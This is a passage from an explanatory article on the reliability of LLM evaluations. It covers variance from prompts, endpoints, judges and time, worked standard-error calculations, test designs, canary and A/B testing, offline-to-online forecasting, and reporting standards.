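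*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the theory on simulated grades for 120 short texts by language learners. In the simulation, three LLM judges graded each text five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of one judge with one wording agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But reliability, the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between the texts, was only 0.74 for a single grade once judges and wordings counted as sources of error. Five runs of one judge with one wording raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example shows how the method works but provides no evidence about real judges.

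A company that will use only one region can treat the region as fixed and skip the others. It still has to sample different times and loads, because the service will run at hours the test didn't cover. Even a test spread over many hours can't cover software updates made after it ends.

A test that repeats calls also has to ensure that each call generates a new reply. Anand (2026) sent each grading request several times in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, but at first 99.8% of the repeats returned stored copies of an earlier reply. Without noticing this, Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

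Researchers disagree about what counts as another prompt of the same kind. Kishore accepts only different wordings of the same instructions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates retrieval as a sample of common strategies. Either choice can be reasonable, but the spread of results across paraphrases poorly predicts how results will change when a team switches to a step-by-step prompt.

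### A worked example

Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across the prompts customers might write and 3 points across the endpoints they might use. The model passes about half of the pass-or-fail items, which is where sampling error is largest, so a single result has a standard deviation of 50 points. With *k* prompts, *m* endpoints and *n* items,

standard error = √( 4² / *k* + 3² / *m* + 50² / *n* )

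| Prompts | Endpoints | Items | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | √(16 + 9 + 2.5) | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | √(16 + 9 + 0.25) | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 3 | 1,000 | √(3.2 + 3 + 2.5) | 2.9 points |

Using ten times as many test items barely reduces the real margin of error, which falls from about ±10.3 points to ±9.8. It also makes the usual confidence interval much more misleading, because that interval accounts for items alone and shrinks from ±3.1 points to ±1.0.

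*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same effect using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Messing had LLM judges score the replies and used the average over three judges and five prompts as the target. The 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

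A narrower claim has a smaller standard error. If the service will use exactly the three tested endpoints, in known proportions, the endpoint term disappears and the standard error falls from 2.9 to about 2.4 points. If it will use one tested prompt on one tested endpoint, only the item term remains, and the first test in the table has a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 5.2.

That figure leaves out variation over time. If accuracy also varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 2 points, running all 1,000 items in one hour gives a standard error of √(2.5 + 4) = 2.5 points. Spreading them over eight randomly chosen hours reduces it to √(2.5 + 0.5) = 1.7 points.

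The formula assumes that the prompts and endpoints are drawn at random from the set the claim covers, and that all members of that set count equally. Five prompts written by one engineer are probably more alike than prompts written by five customers, so they would make the spread look too small. The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviations and that the effects of prompt and endpoint are additive.

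### Interactions and small numbers of endpoints

The effects of prompt and endpoint aren't additive if a prompt works well on most endpoints but badly on one, perhaps because that provider's template mangles it. If these interactions have a standard deviation of 3 points, they raise the error of the one-prompt, one-endpoint test from 5.2 to 6.0 points. With 15 combinations of prompt and endpoint, they mostly average out and raise the error only from 2.9 to 3.0 points.

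Interactions matter most when the claim is a ranking, since a prompt or judge that favours every model equally leaves the order unchanged. Anand had nine LLM judges grade 42 systems and found that adding items could not correct for a judge that favoured a particular system. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests, one judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items it graded. When the analysis included only the six current-generation judges, that limit was 0.80.

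Those limits apply to judges that grade each reply on a scale. When the judges compared two replies directly, the limit rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. An evaluator can sometimes gain more by changing the grading method than by adding judges.

Having few endpoints also makes it hard to estimate the standard deviation of scores across endpoints. An estimate of 3 points based on three endpoints has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 19 points, even if the endpoints' scores follow a normal distribution and contain no other error. The standard error of the 15-combination test could then be anywhere from 2.6 to 11 points.

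Prompts are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Endpoints are harder to add because only a few providers may offer the model. An evaluator with three endpoints is often better off reporting a score for each and limiting the claim to those three.

### Full crossing and cheaper designs

A fully crossed test runs every item with every combination of prompt and endpoint. With 1,000 items, five prompts and three endpoints, that takes 15,000 calls. The evaluator can instead assign each item at random to one of the 15 combinations, with about 67 items in each. This takes only 1,000 calls and still has the standard error of 2.9 points shown in the table.

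Full crossing is slightly more precise because it also averages out random variation in individual replies. If half the variance in single results comes from this variation and half from differences in item difficulty, full crossing lowers the error from 2.9 to 2.7 points, at 15 times the price. Its main advantage is measuring each combination with a margin of about ±3 points. With 67 items per combination, the margin is ±12 points, so the test can detect a broken endpoint but not an eight-point loss.

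Another way to keep the test small is to vary one thing at a time, for example by trying five prompts on the first of three endpoints and then one of those prompts on the other two. This design uses seven combinations and is easy to explain, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when one of the other four prompts runs on the third endpoint.

Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot before the main test to find out which facets matter. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. That share depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer and led to many cut-off replies. Including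 it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

The objection that such a test costs too much is partly right. Even when the number of calls stays the same, someone has to write and check the prompts, open accounts with several providers, and find out why one of them returns empty replies. For agent benchmarks that cost as much to run as ARC-AGI-3, repeating the test under many conditions may be too expensive. A company that has settled on one prompt and one endpoint doesn't need to test others, and a company choosing between models 30 points apart probably needs only a simple test.

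Messing's projections for AILuminate suggest that enlarging the design eventually adds little precision for its cost. At the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9%. Using three prompts and three judges would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would reduce it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. NAAIMES describes what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize as an open question. One cheap approach is to vary only the one or two facets that have large effects in a pilot, and to limit the claim to the tested conditions for the other facets.

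### Shadow runs, gradual release and A/B tests

A company can use its live service to test conditions that are hard to reproduce offline. In a shadow run, it sends copies of live requests to the new system and stores the replies without showing them to users. This tests the current mix of requests at the current load, so it can reveal slow replies, parsing errors and unfamiliar inputs before any user is affected. Like a replay of old conversations, it can't show how users would react to the new replies. The company must also stop the new system from taking real actions, such as issuing a customer a second refund.

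In a gradual release, some users get the new system's replies. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a version in which the new system, called a canary, handles about 10% of live traffic. If its results hold up during a monitoring period, it takes over the rest. If they get worse, the company's software automatically switches back to the old system. The paper recommends this step because a fix can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual real documents.

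A small canary limits the harm but is slow to detect small losses. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88%, a company needs about 2,300 requests to the canary and 20,000 to the old system. With an even split, about 3,800 requests to each would be enough. Both figures assume independent requests, so they would be higher if a few heavy users sent much of the traffic. The comparison can be unfair if the canary goes to staff or to one region first, since those users may ask easier questions.

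An A/B test avoids that bias by assigning users to the two versions at random. Apart from sampling error, any difference in outcomes is then due to the version. This is the best evidence of the new version's effect on those users in that period, but the company still has to extrapolate to other users and later months. A/B tests also tend to measure behaviour, such as return visits, which may be a poor guide to whether answers were right. *SAGE* (2026), a study of job-search alerts, reports one test in which a measure of ranking quality rose by 8.43%, while the number of daily users rose by 0.12%.

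### Offline forecasts compared with A/B tests

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) checked offline forecasts against A/B tests of a conversational assistant at Meta. Each candidate version replied to 4,832 stored conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then converted the difference in this estimate between the candidate and the current version into a forecast of engagement over seven days. The researchers applied this formula unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, in which the A/B tests found 68 significant changes.

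| Method | Changes forecast | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| Classifier with formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |

The formula made the forecasts much better, but mainly for comparisons between models in different capability tiers. In those 35 comparisons, the classifier alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The formula's term for the difference in tier corrected this. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 was 66.7% with the formula and 63.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

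Li, Nath and colleagues made every forecast before users saw the candidate, but chose their method of analysis afterwards. They recommend using the forecasts to choose which candidates to A/B test, and still rely on the A/B test for the launch decision. The forecasts also predict engagement, so a candidate could do well on them without giving better answers.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), a researcher at Spotify, writes that to skip an A/B test, a company needs a record of past changes of the same kind, with each change's measured effect offline and online. Measurement noise can make the link between offline and online effects look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in online effects, but the measured ones explain only 24%. Schultzberg's method corrects for this and allows a release without an A/B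 test only if the risk that the change doesn't help users is below a set limit.

When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the link was so weak that every change would still have needed an A/B test. The link can also change over time. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), one association between an offline and an online measure switched sign between two phases of experiments. A company that stops running A/B tests would not notice such a switch, so Schultzberg recommends still testing a random share of the changes that the rule would release without a test.

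### A release gate with no outside users

Maiorano's companion study on automated self-testing followed release decisions for the marketing assistant, but only inside the company. In 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate approved the build 36 times and rejected it twice. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one, instead of the required 80%. Without that check, the gate would have approved both builds.

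Maiorano reports that no approved build led to a rejection in later runs. This is weak evidence that the approvals were right, because the same gate was used to evaluate the later runs and the assistant had no outside users whose behaviour could have contradicted its results. The test also grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, so the success rates at the start and end aren't directly comparable. The study shows that a gate can catch a large regression in staging. The company would need to compare the gate's approvals with results from a canary or an A/B test after launch to find out whether they predict good service.

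### What a report should state

Readers can judge whether a result transfers only if they know what the evaluator varied. For each condition, a report should state which values the evaluator tested, how they were chosen, and whether they represent a wider set. If there were several values, it should also give the spread between them. This table lists the main conditions and what Maiorano's retrieval tests used.

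| Condition | What to state | Maiorano's retrieval tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Three named OpenAI models |
| Prompt | Full text, and how many the evaluator tried | One fixed prompt |
| Endpoint | Provider, region and settings | Azure, one unnamed region |
| Items | Source, number and sampling method | Three samples of 60 queries per collection |
| Time | Dates, hours, repeats and failed requests | Latest valid run of each configuration |
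| Grading | Judge, its prompt and any human check | An unnamed LLM judge, no human check |

Many papers omit details about how a test was run. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, human coders found that only 16.7% stated whether the evaluators had run the test more than once. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, a public collection of evaluation records, treats a missing field as a claim the evaluator didn't make. By that rule, a report that doesn't mention the region makes no claim about other regions.

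In Maiorano's tests on three samples of 60 FiQA questions, with one fixed prompt, five retrieved passages and one Azure region, gpt-4.1-mini had a mean faithfulness of 0.78 and gpt-5.2 had 0.39. An LLM judge produced these scores, and nobody checked them against human grades. The results don't establish the wider claim that gpt-4.1-mini is more faithful than gpt-5.2 on finance questions.

To support the shorter claim, Maiorano would need to add a second judge, human grades for a sample of the answers, and several prompts, including some written for gpt-5.2. The test would also need finance questions from other sources, since FiQA is a single collection. Testing more regions could probably wait, because the main doubts about the faithfulness gap concern the prompt and the judge.
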